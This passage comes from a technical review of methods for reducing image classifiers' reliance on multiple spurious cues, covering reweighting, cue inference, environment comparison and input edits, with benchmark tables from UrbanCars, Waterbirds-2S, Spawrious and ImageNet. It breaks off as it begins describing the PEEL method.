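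All eight runs also improve the joint gap, so accuracy rises somewhat on the worst kind of image and falls on another kind, as the additive rule predicts when a method covers one of two cues. Labelling the background gives a better joint gap than labelling the object for every method except Group DRO, where the two are nearly equal. ERM relies more on the background than on the object, so an engineer who can label only one cue should probably choose the one with the larger gap under standard training.

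A single gap can mislead. Group DRO with background labels has a background gap of only −4.2, but its accuracy falls from 69.1% when only the object is wrong to 39.5% when the background is wrong as well. The domain-independent classifier scores 67.7% and 69.5% on the same two kinds of image, as one would expect from a model that has stopped using the background.

### Why DFR failed in one study and worked in another

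DFR assumes that a standard network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues have good evidence for this on Waterbirds. They trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. They also found that the network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background shown separately, which independently supports the additive rule.

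The assumption has limits. In a harder test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half as the core feature. The vehicle could not be recovered well from the network's features when the digit matched the label in every image, but it could when the digit matched in 99% or 95% of them. Retraining the last layer also only partly changed what an ImageNet network relies on. For images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, it raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on images with scrambled textures raised the share to 81.4%.

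On UrbanCars, however, the cues are imperfect, so DFR ought to work. Li and colleagues found a joint gap of −45.2, which means 44.5% accuracy when both cues are wrong. Alavi reran the test in 2026 and found a joint gap of −3.6 and a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. Accuracy when both cues were wrong was about 91%, about twice what Li and colleagues found.

The most obvious difference is the data used to fit the new layer. Li's team refitted it on a balanced subset of the training set, which leaves 10 images in each of the eight groups. The network had already trained on all 80 images and may have recognised the exceptions from memorised details. Alavi used separate validation images, with 125 in each group. Kirichenko and colleagues report that held-out images work significantly better than reused ones, so this difference looks like a sufficient explanation.

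A shortage of images can't be the whole explanation, and it may not be the main one. Li's team also tried a version of their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, that froze the standard network and trained only new final layers, using thousands of images with swapped backgrounds or objects. Its joint gap was −43.3, compared with −5.9 when the rest of the network could change too. Alavi also retrained only the last layer on edited training images and got a joint gap of −1.3, so reusing training images did no harm in that case.

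With edited training images, the two frozen networks differ by 42 points, about as much as the two DFR results. This suggests that the networks themselves differed in how well their features represented the car. Li's team trained for up to 300 epochs (passes through the data) and used group labels to pick the best epoch. Alavi trained for 100 epochs with a decaying learning rate and random crops, on a rebuilt version of the dataset with slightly different car outlines. Alavi's ERM model also started out a little less dependent on the cues, with a joint gap of −61.4.

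The comparison isn't clean, because the final layers were also edited and combined in different ways. Refitting the last layer of one network on both kinds of data would give a clean comparison. Until someone does that, neither −45.2 nor −3.6 is a reliable estimate of DFR's performance with two cues. Kirichenko and colleagues describe DFR as highly robust to the choice of base network, but their benchmarks mostly have one cue.

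Alavi's result also depends on the balanced validation set that comes with UrbanCars. In data collected like the training set, someone would have to label about 100,000 images to find 125 from each of the two rarest groups.

### What happens as groups empty

Adding more cues makes this problem worse very quickly. Subsampling needs at least one image from every group. Reweighting keeps all the images but gives a few of them enormous weights. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average. For independent cues of strengths ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, making all the groups count equally gives

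effective sample size = number of images × 4ρ₁(1 − ρ₁) × 4ρ₂(1 − ρ₂) × …

At a strength of 0.95, each cue divides the effective sample size by about five.

| Cues of strength 0.95 | Effective size of 8,000 images | Images to search for 125 in every group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,520 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 289 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 55 | 2 million |
| 4 | 10 | 40 million |

The middle column is optimistic, since no weight can help a group that has no images. With four cues, about seven of the 32 groups would be empty in a typical set of 8,000 images. The domain-independent classifier has a similar problem. Only six of its 16 heads, those where two cues indicate one class and two indicate the other, would normally receive several images of both classes, about nine of each.

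Weighting the remaining groups equally doesn't remove the correlation either. If a dataset with four cues has no images in which three or four are wrong, 11 flip groups remain: one with no wrong cues, four with one and six with two. A rule that follows the majority of the cues is right in the first five groups and tied in the other six. If it guesses randomly on ties, it is right 73% of the time, which happens to be about as accurate as using the animal alone in Alavi's cat and dog photographs.

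Alavi tested the group-label methods on those photographs and on Waterbirds-2S, which has two cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds-2S, two cues | Cats and dogs, four cues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 43.6% |
| All cues randomised | 98.2% | 70.9% |

Alavi attributes the low scores in the last column to the nearly empty groups. A second cause, at least for DFR, is that the cat and dog network's features seem to contain little about the animal. The network started from random weights, and retraining only its last layer on images with edited cues gave 19.0%. The pretrained Waterbirds-2S network did not have this problem, so the experiments don't show how much of the drop comes from the number of cues. Alavi also did not tune the rival methods separately for each dataset, so their scores may be somewhat low.

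Groups can also be empty when there is only one cue. In the hard many-to-many split of Spawrious, the test combinations of breed and background don't appear in the training images or in the validation images that Alavi held out. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 34.1% to 40.2%, and DFR raised it to 44.1%.

Shrestha and colleagues, who built Biased MNIST, tested seven mitigation methods on data with many cues at once, including the position of the digit. They concluded that the methods did not scale to multiple forms of bias, exploited hidden biases and were highly sensitive to the data used for tuning. Crossing all seven cues in Biased MNIST would give far more groups than images. If an engineer crossed only a few cues and left out position, the method would have no labels for position, as with the unlabelled object in UrbanCars.

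### Treating each cue separately

One way to limit the number of groups is to avoid crossing the cues. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities, such as "female", "black" or "Muslim". Crossing all eight with the label would give 512 groups. The standard protocol instead uses 16 overlapping groups, each defined by one identity and one label. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the worst accuracy across these 16 groups was 55.6% for ERM, 69.9% for Group DRO and 70.1% for DFR. The overlapping groups are large enough to train on, but accuracy on comments that mention two identities could be lower than on any of the 16 groups.

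BAdd, by Sarridis and colleagues, needs labels for each cue but no groups. During training it adds features that represent the cues to the network's own features just before the final layer. The final layer can then use the added features to detect the cues, so extracting them from the image does little to reduce the training loss. BAdd omits the added features at test time. The work grows in proportion to the number of cues instead of doubling with each one.

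BAdd removes the need for the network to learn the cues, but the training data still lacks counterexamples. When the added features explain most of the labels, the training signal for the core feature should be weak, as it is in a network that has already learned the cues.

Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation, a method from 2025, also starts by feeding the main network with features from a separate encoder for each cue. It then fine-tunes the network while suppressing the parts of each update that point in the cues' directions. MIMM-X, a 2025 method designed for medical images, penalises the mutual information between the features used for diagnosis and those that represent each spurious factor. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if they are independent.

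Kim and colleagues (2024) also use groups but combine their losses differently. They sort the training images so that different groups encourage different shortcuts, and during training they adjust the weights on the groups' losses to reduce conflicts between the groups. Among models in which no group can improve without another getting worse, they seek the one that performs best on its worst group. Their test set, MultiCelebA, contains celebrity faces with more than one cue. The method addresses the Whac-A-Mole effect directly, but it still needs examples of the groups.

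Methods that handle cues one at a time can also miss predictive information in their combination. Suppose an engineer reweights data with three cues so that all three are wrong in a quarter of the images, and exactly one is wrong in each of the other quarters, a different one each time. Each cue is then right half the time and looks harmless on its own, but a majority vote of the three is still right 75% of the time.

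With two cues, balancing each one separately does not stop a model from relying on both. In UrbanCars, the 760 images in which exactly one cue is wrong are balanced for both the background and the object. A model that gives the two cues equal weight is not penalized on these images, because the cues always cancel, but it would fail when both are wrong. Training needs at least some images in which both cues contradict the label, or edited images that serve the same purpose.

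### Removing only enough of the cues

Zheng and Makar (2022) start from a long list of auxiliary labels, only some of which correspond to shortcuts. Their method first identifies a sufficient set of shortcuts and then trains a predictor that is robust to changes in those shortcuts. They show in theory and in experiments that this makes better use of limited data than making the predictor robust to everything on the list.

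In the earlier simulation with five cues, covering the two strongest was enough. Reweighting to balance only those two leaves an effective sample size of 17% of the data, compared with 12% for all five. The difference is modest because the weaker cues need little reweighting. It would be much larger if the list contained several strong cues that carried the same information.

A sufficient set can stop being sufficient if the core feature becomes noisier. In this example, covering the same two cues is no longer enough once the core feature's reliability falls from 95% to below about 88%.

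### Medical images

Medical imaging suits these methods in one respect, because hospitals already record many of the cues. SpurBreast, a 2025 dataset of breast MRI scans, is based on a search of more than 100 recorded features of patients, scanners and imaging protocols. Two stood out as spurious signals: the magnetic field strength of the scanner, which affects the whole image, and the orientation of the image, which affects its spatial layout. When one of these signals was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, networks did well on validation scans with the same correlation but failed on unbiased ones.

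Marks on the image are less likely to be in the records. Li and colleagues point to models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays that became much less accurate without the hospital tags. A team that balances its data for scanner type but has no labels for tags, tokens or pen marks has the same limitation as the experiments with labels for only one cue. Its model will probably make more errors on scans where the unrecorded cue is misleading.

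When several cues have the same source, like the tokens and grainy images of the hospital described earlier, it may be better to label the source. Suppose two hospitals differ in three such cues. Crossing the cues with the diagnosis gives 16 groups, many of them nearly empty, while crossing the hospital with the diagnosis gives only four. Making those four groups equally common removes the correlation between the diagnosis and all three cues. The hospital is a sufficient set by itself, and is the confounder in the strict sense. This method works only if both hospitals have patients with and without pneumonia, and only for cues that depend on the hospital alone. If each hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, the look of those images will still predict the diagnosis after balancing, so that cue needs its own labels.

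## Methods that infer the cues or compare environments

When the cues are unlabelled, a training method needs another way to identify the images that are exceptions to them. Some methods use the mistakes of a half-trained network, but these methods tend to find one cue and miss the rest. Others compare data collected under different conditions and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them, so they can't detect a cue that is equally strong in every condition.

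### Treating early mistakes as exceptions

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, is the simplest method of this kind:

1. Train a reference network in the standard way, but only for a short time.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network from the start, counting each listed image λ times.

JTT relies on the reference network learning the cue before the core feature. For example, if 8,000 images have the two cues of UrbanCars, each of strength 0.95, and the reference network has so far learned only the background, it misclassifies the 400 images in which the background disagrees with the label. The table shows the results for λ = 19.

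| Images in which | Number | On the list? | Weight in the second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 7,220 | No | 7,220 |
| Only the background disagrees | 380 | Yes | 7,220 |
| Only the object disagrees | 380 | No | 380 |
| Both disagree | 20 | Yes | 380 |

The background now agrees with the label in exactly half of the weighted data, so its salience is zero. The object still agrees with the label in 95% of the weighted data, and would for any λ, because it does so in 95% of both the listed and the unlisted images. JTT has covered the background as well as an engineer with background labels could, but not the object. If the reference network had learned the object first, JTT would have covered the object instead of the background.

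The engineer also has to choose λ. At λ = 100, the background would disagree with the label in 84% of the weighted data, and the second network would learn to treat an urban background as evidence of a country car.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains both networks at the same time. The first network's loss function gives more influence to images that the network already classifies with confidence, which reinforces whatever pattern it learned first. The second network weights each image by

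weight = loss of the first network ÷ (loss of the first network + loss of the second network)

If the first network assigns 95% probability to the label that the background suggests, and the second still assigns 50% to each label, an image whose background suggests the wrong label has a weight of 0.81 and any other image has a weight of 0.07. The object again agrees with the label equally often in both groups of images, so the weighting doesn't change its correlation with the label.

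Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues (2021), uses a reference network to divide the training images into two artificial environments. It chooses the division for which the relation between the network's outputs and the labels differs most across the two environments, then trains a new network to do well in both. DebiAN, by Li, Hoogs and Xu, uses a network that repeatedly splits each class into two parts on which the classifier's accuracy differs, rather than a fixed reference network. The classifier trains to reduce that difference. *Partition-and-Debias* argues that, in theory, this can remove only one dominant cue.

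### Results with two cues

Li and colleagues tested all four methods on UrbanCars, with reference networks trained for one or two epochs.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
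| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |

When its reference model is trained for one epoch, EIIL nearly removes the background gap but more than doubles the object gap. Training the reference model for two epochs instead reduces the object gap and widens the background gap. The one-epoch result is similar to that of Group DRO with background labels, which had a background gap of −4.2 and an object gap of −26.9. In that case, EIIL has in effect reconstructed the background labels, and it shares the drawback of having labels for only one cue. DebiAN barely differs from ERM.

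The training history explains the one-epoch results well. After one epoch, the standard network's predictions on balanced images matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, they matched each cue about 71% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that a two-epoch reference is better at identifying exceptions to the object cue. That explanation seems incomplete, because a network that followed both cues equally should misclassify exceptions to both, and the second training should then reduce reliance on both. Counting the training images that the two-epoch reference misclassified would settle the question.

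The number of epochs therefore partly determines which cue the method removes, and choosing it well requires knowing what the cues are. Li and colleagues also used cue labels to choose when to stop training, so the results depend partly on those labels.

Alavi reran some of the methods with a different training schedule. JTT with a one-epoch reference had a background gap of −1.2, an object gap of −16.4 and a joint gap of −16.5. The joint gap nearly equals the object gap, as expected when a model has stopped using the background. EIIL had little effect in this run, with an object gap of −10.1, the same as ERM's. The large widening that Li and colleagues found therefore depends on the training set-up.

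JTT also caused the Whac-A-Mole effect on Waterbirds-2S, the bird photographs with a background cue and a watermark cue. It raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.7% on images where only the background is misleading, but lowered it from 97.3% to 86.6% where only the watermark is misleading. Where both are misleading, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. On the cat and dog photographs with four cues, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%.

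The most extreme case comes from Multi-Color MNIST, where the left background colour is a stronger cue to the digit than the right one. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of several methods on each kind of image.

| Method | Both colours agree | Only the right disagrees | Only the left disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% |
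| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| EIIL | 100.0% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% |
| DebiAN | 100.0% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% |

LfF eliminated the model's reliance on the left colour, but the resulting model almost always follows the right colour. Its average over the four columns is 52.0%, below the 58.2% of standard training. EIIL and DebiAN did better here than on UrbanCars because they reduced reliance on the left colour without greatly increasing reliance on the right one. Still, the best method that did not use an extra, unbiased dataset reached only 24.1% when both colours were wrong. The training data contain very few such images.

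On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer with each method and measured reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Most changes from LfF, JTT and DebiAN were below one point. The watermark's effect on the carton class rose from 30 points to between 32 and 36, but the class has only 50 validation images, so the largest increase amounts to three images. EIIL lowered overall accuracy by about 5 points and increased the drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

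### Methods designed for several unknown cues

Partition-and-Debias looks for cues at several depths of a network, rather than in one early snapshot, which may reveal only one cue. Its design came from an experiment on Biased MNIST, the digit set with seven cues. A standard ResNet-18 recognised only 33.7% of the digits. Li, Vo and Nakayama froze this network and trained small classifiers to predict each attribute from the output of each of its four blocks. Textures were easiest to predict from the first block, position and scale from the last, and most other attributes from the third.

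They therefore attach a separate pair of classifiers, called an "expert", to each block. One classifier in each pair mainly learns easy patterns, and the other gives more weight to the images that the first classifies poorly, much as in LfF. A penalty discourages neighbouring experts from learning the same cue. Later in training, the method combines the core features of one image with the cue features of another and trains the model to predict the label of the image that supplied the core features. A final module weights the four experts' predictions.

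The approach treats cues as a single cue if they are at the same depth. Two colour cues, or a border and a corner patch, might well be easiest to read at the same depth, in which case the expert at that depth would have the same problem as LfF. Each expert also depends on the assumption that networks learn cues before the core feature.

Sebra ranks the images in each class by how quickly the network learns them. It steers training so that the network learns images with many agreeing cues first and those with fewer later. SPARE, by Yang and colleagues (2024), groups the images in each class by the network's outputs early in training and then samples small groups more often. It can form more than two groups per class, so in principle it can separate exceptions to one cue from exceptions to another.

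ShortcutProbe, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), works on a network that has finished training. It searches the network's features for a few directions that act as shortcuts, using held-out images with class labels but no cue labels. It then refits the final layer to minimise

5 × (loss on the full features) ÷ (loss on the shortcut part of the features)

The ratio is small when the layer classifies well from the full features and badly from the shortcut directions alone.

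Alavi compared the three on UrbanCars.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| SPARE | 98.0% | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |

Sebra greatly reduced the joint gap but widened the object gap, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.5 points over three training runs. SPARE helped less. Alavi reimplemented SPARE from its published description because no code was available, and again did not tune the competing methods.

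ShortcutProbe used no cue labels, but its result beats the 86.9% scored by DFR, which used labels for both cues. On Waterbirds-2S, which also has two cues, ShortcutProbe reached only 67.7%, barely above ERM's 66.5%. The number of held-out images that ERM misclassifies may explain the difference.

| Test set | ERM, worst group | ShortcutProbe, worst group | Held-out images that ERM misclassifies, per class |
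|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 88.5% | 143 and 76 |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 82.4% | 413 and 489 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 85.6% | 70 and 44 |
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 67.7% | 6 and 6 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 55.1% | 1 to 9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 32.7% | 0 to 5 |

ShortcutProbe works when the held-out set includes dozens of images the model misclassifies and fails when it includes only a few. The UrbanCars validation set is balanced, so half of its images have a mismatched background and half have a mismatched object. Because of this balance, refitting the final layer on these images removes most of the reliance on the cues without needing cue labels. The 88.5% is therefore probably due more to the validation set than to the search for shortcuts. When held-out images come from the same source as the training images, results are likely to be closer to the Waterbirds-2S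 result.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, a method that uses several pretrained networks to look for cues. For each network, CHORD splits each class into images whose features lie near the class average and images whose features lie nearer to another class. It then tests each split in the features of the model that needs repair. If shrinking the differences between the two parts moves a misplaced image back to its own class, CHORD treats that image as an exception and gives it more weight when refitting the final layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with only the model's own features, 89.1% with the other networks added, and 75.3% when random splits replaced the other networks' splits.

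They also tested one CHORD model on recordings of 91 actors speaking with six emotions, using five definitions of the groups based on the speakers' sex, race and age. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 67.0% across the definitions, compared with 59.6% for ERM. Untuned Group DRO averaged 59.2%, even though each model had labels for the attribute used in its test. It is encouraging that a single model improves under all five definitions, but four of them vary only one attribute, so the test provides little evidence about speakers for whom several cues fail at once. CHORD also refits its final layer on validation data, so its results on benchmarks whose validation images are balanced need the same caution as ShortcutProbe's.

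### Comparing environments

An environment is a subset of the training data collected under one set of conditions, such as all the X-rays from one hospital. If a cue predicts the label better in one hospital than in another, while the core feature predicts it equally well in both, a method can use that difference to distinguish the cue from the core feature.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment:

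minimise the sum over all environments of (average loss in the environment)

on condition that no other final classifier using the same features has a lower loss in any environment

This condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

objective = sum over all environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss at s = 1)²]

Here s is a number that multiplies all the model's outputs. The slope is zero when the outputs are, on the whole, neither overconfident nor underconfident in that environment.

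Risk extrapolation (REx), by Krueger and colleagues (2021), penalises differences in the loss itself. Its most common form is

objective = sum over all environments of the loss + β × (variance of the loss across environments)

Suppose an engineer applies these objectives to two equally large collections of photographs with two spurious cues, the background and a watermark. The core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in both collections. The background agrees with the label 95% of the time in the first collection and 75% in the second, while the watermark agrees 95% of the time in both. All three are independent given the label.

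The best weight for the background is 2.94 in the first collection and 1.10 in the second, so a classifier that uses it can't be best in both. The best weight for the watermark is 2.94 in both. IRM's exact condition and REx with a very large β therefore lead to the same solution, which drops the background and keeps the core feature and the watermark. A predictor that used only the core feature would also meet both objectives' invariance requirements, but its average loss would be 0.33 instead of 0.12.

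| Predictor | First collection | Second collection | Only background disagrees | Only watermark disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.8% | 96.0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| IRM or REx | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Core feature only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Without the background, the watermark outweighs the core feature, so accuracy on images where only the watermark is wrong falls from 90% to zero. This is the Whac-A-Mole effect again. The engineer could not detect the problem from the training data, because the new predictor is equally accurate in both collections. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for training with edited inputs, where making a model invariant to some cues can leave it dependent on the rest.

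### How many environments it takes

Two collections can be too few even when both cues vary. Suppose the background has a strength of 0.95 in the first collection and 0.75 in the second, and the watermark has a strength of 0.75 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A feature could count how many of the two cues point to label A. In either collection, the odds of A are 57 to 1 when both cues point to it and 1 to 1 when only one does. The count is therefore a perfectly invariant feature, and a predictor that uses only the count has the same loss in both collections.

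Neither IRM nor REx rules out this model. Together the two cues add 4.04 to the log-odds, against 2.20 for the core feature, so the model fails whenever both cues are wrong. A third collection in which both cues have a strength of 0.75 would expose the problem, because the two cues together give odds of only 9 to 1 there.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this in 2021 for linear models and normally distributed features. If the number of environments is at most the number of spurious dimensions, some predictor meets IRM's condition, uses the spurious features and has a lower loss than the truly invariant predictor. IRM removes all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. Four cues that each take up one dimension would therefore require five environments. For nonlinear models, they showed that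 a predictor can satisfy the practical objective and still behave like a conventionally trained one on most data unlike the training environments.

Wang, Si, Li and Zhao proposed a more direct approach, invariant-feature subspace recovery, in 2022. It calculates the average features of each class in each environment and discards the directions in which these averages change between environments, treating them as spurious. Removing d spurious dimensions this way again takes d + 1 environments. A second version compares the features' covariance across environments, and the number of environments it needs does not grow with d. This helps a great deal when there are many cues, but only if the variance of the spurious features differs between environments.

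Adding more environments does not help with a cue that never varies across them. If 100 hospitals mark their pneumonia scans the same way, neither method can identify the mark as a cue from these scans.

IRM has also performed worse in practice than simpler methods with the same information. Alavi gave it group labels on UrbanCars, and its worst-group accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO. Its background gap was −10.9, slightly wider than ERM's. On CelebA it scored 34.3%, about 10 points below ERM.

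### Why some outside information is necessary

In 2022 Lin and colleagues proved that learning which features are invariant is impossible in general without environment labels or other side information. To illustrate the proof, suppose a dataset has two features, one that agrees with the label 95% of the time and another that agrees 80% of the time. Either could be the core feature, with the other a cue that will reverse next year. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method produces the same predictor. If that predictor relies on either feature, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

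JTT, LfF and related methods get around this by assuming that networks learn the cues before the core feature. That is often true, but it can't be confirmed from the data. If a network learned the core feature first, JTT would give extra weight to images in which the core feature is misleading or hard to read.

Changing the network's architecture doesn't supply the missing information either. Xu and colleagues tried several designs meant to separate what sound and video share from what is specific to the video, using training data in which a cue matched the event in every example. On test data where the cue no longer matched, the squared error was 0.18 for a standard network, 0.16 for one that compressed the video into a small code, and 0.15 for one that had to reconstruct the video from the code it used for the sound. Training with edited cues reduced the error to 0.002.

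The side information can be something other than a label for each cue. Lin and colleagues derived conditions under which an additional variable, such as the year or place of collection, is enough to divide the data into useful environments. Balanced validation images are also side information, because someone had to know the cues to balance them.

### Spawrious many-to-many

The hard many-to-many version of Spawrious is a severe test of both approaches. Its test set swaps the backgrounds between two pairs of dog breeds. Alavi used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

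| Method | Cue information | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 61.3% | 34.1% |
| EIIL | None | 61.7% | 29.9% |
| SPARE | None | 58.5% | 24.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 60.6% | 32.7% |
| JTT | Group labels for validation | 63.5% | 26.6% |
| IRM | Group labels for training and validation | 66.0% | 35.4% |

No method without group labels beat ERM by a meaningful margin, and accuracy on the worst groups was mostly lower. The training data contain no picture of a bulldog in the mountains, and ERM misclassified at most five held-out images per breed. Early mistakes are therefore of little use here, because the mistakes that matter involve combinations the network never sees in training.

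Comparing environments has a related limit. No matter how an engineer divides the training pictures, every picture with a beach or snow shows a bulldog or a dachshund, so that part of the correlation is the same in every environment. IRM's average accuracy was 4.7 points higher than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, which is within the variation between training runs.

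## Methods that edit the inputs

Reweighting methods depend on the few training images in which a cue contradicts the label, and editing the images creates more of them. Randomising a cue in every training image makes it agree with the label only half the time, so it no longer predicts the label. In the set of 8,000 cat and dog images with four cues, the expected number of images with all four cues wrong was 0.05. Randomising all four cues raises this to 500, because each of the 16 combinations of right and wrong cues is then expected to make up a sixteenth of the images.

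The edit has to leave the core feature unchanged and pick the spurious feature's new value at random. Always swapping urban and country backgrounds would turn a cue of strength 0.95 into one of strength 0.05, and the model would then learn the opposite correlation between background and label.

### General augmentation

Engineers routinely distort training images to improve accuracy, a practice called augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a square, and AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Li and colleagues tested these methods on UrbanCars, along with spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs. None of the five methods requires knowledge of the spurious cues.

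| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

CutMix reduces the object gap but triples the background gap. When both cues are wrong, the model is right on only 10% of images, so it is nearly a background classifier. The mixed labels are a likely cause, because a pasted rectangle that contains only field still counts towards the label "country car", which rewards the network for recognising fields.

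An experiment with a single spurious cue supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained on Waterbirds after removing every image with a mismatched background. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with standard training and 15.9% with a mixture of Mixup, CutMix and random colour changes. When they kept the mismatched images, the mixture made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.3%).

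On ImageNet, however, CutMix nearly halved the drop in a ResNet-50's accuracy caused by a watermark. CutMix can suppress one cue and strengthen another because a pasted rectangle can cover or split a watermark in the centre of an image, whereas almost any piece of a field is still recognisable as a field.

### Edits aimed at one cue

Li and colleagues also tested a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues on UrbanCars. As Roder and Schweighofer describe it, the method fills in either the foreground or its surroundings. It trains the network to be more confident in the true class when the surroundings are filled in and less confident when the foreground is. The object gap closed to +0.4, while the background gap was −16.0 and the joint gap −19.4. Li and colleagues count this as amplified reliance on the background, but the background gap changed by only 0.7 points from ERM, which is too little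 to support that. The model seems to have stopped using the object and kept using the background as before.

On ImageNet, they retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-50, using one edit for each of three cues. The watermark edit overlays a watermark on random images, the texture edit repaints images in the style of paintings, and the background edit replaces the background. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls with each change to the test images. For the carton class, where adding a watermark raises accuracy, it shows the gain.

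| Training of the final layer | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss from repainted texture | Loss from random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark edit | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture edit | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background edit | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each edit works best against its own cue. Li and colleagues argue that the texture edit also increases reliance on the watermark, because repainting an image leaves the watermark visible or makes it stand out more. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons again amounts to only three images, and the loss over all classes grew by only half a point. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence of the Whac-A-Mole effect than ImageNet does.

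### Last Layer Ensemble

Training one final layer on all the edited images together would be the obvious way to remove several cues. Li and colleagues suspected that the edits would interfere with one another, as repainting might with the watermark. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, therefore gives each kind of edit its own final layer:

1. The engineer lists the cues and provides an edit for each.
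2. Each training image goes through a shared network, either unedited or with one kind of edit.
3. Each kind of edit has a separate final layer that trains only on images with that edit. Unedited images have one too.
4. Another layer, the shift classifier, learns to recognise from the shared features which edit an image has had. Its errors don't update the shared network, so they can't push that network to keep information about the cues.
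5. For a new image, the method combines the final layers according to the shift classifier's probabilities:

output = sum over kinds of edit of (probability that the image is of that kind) × (output of that kind's final layer)

An image that looks repainted, for example, gets most of its answer from the layer that trained on repainted images.

On UrbanCars, the method reached 96.7% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of −2.1 points, an object gap of −2.7 and a joint gap of −5.9. Every other method in Li and colleagues' comparison that did not use cue labels had a joint gap of at least 19 points.

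| Version | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss from repainted texture | Loss from random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |
| One final layer for all edits | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Separate layers, plain average | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |

Against the watermark, a single layer trained on all the edits does nearly as well as the full method, so most of that gain comes from the edits. The separate layers help mainly with texture, although on a second texture test, which uses artistic renderings of 200 classes, the single layer lost 52.6 points and the full method lost 54.9. The separate layers also need the shift classifier, because in a plain average the layers trained without watermark edits outweigh the one trained with them.

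The method needs no labels for individual images, but the engineer must know the number and type of cues. Li and colleagues knew both for UrbanCars because they had built it, and they could write a watermark edit for ImageNet only because they had already found the watermark. If the engineer misses a cue, the method includes no edit for it, and by the additive rule the model may then make more errors on images in which that cue is wrong.

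### Testing candidate edits with PEEL

Alavi designed PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) to work out which edits a model needs. It starts from a conventionally trained network and an empty bank of edits, and repeats these steps:

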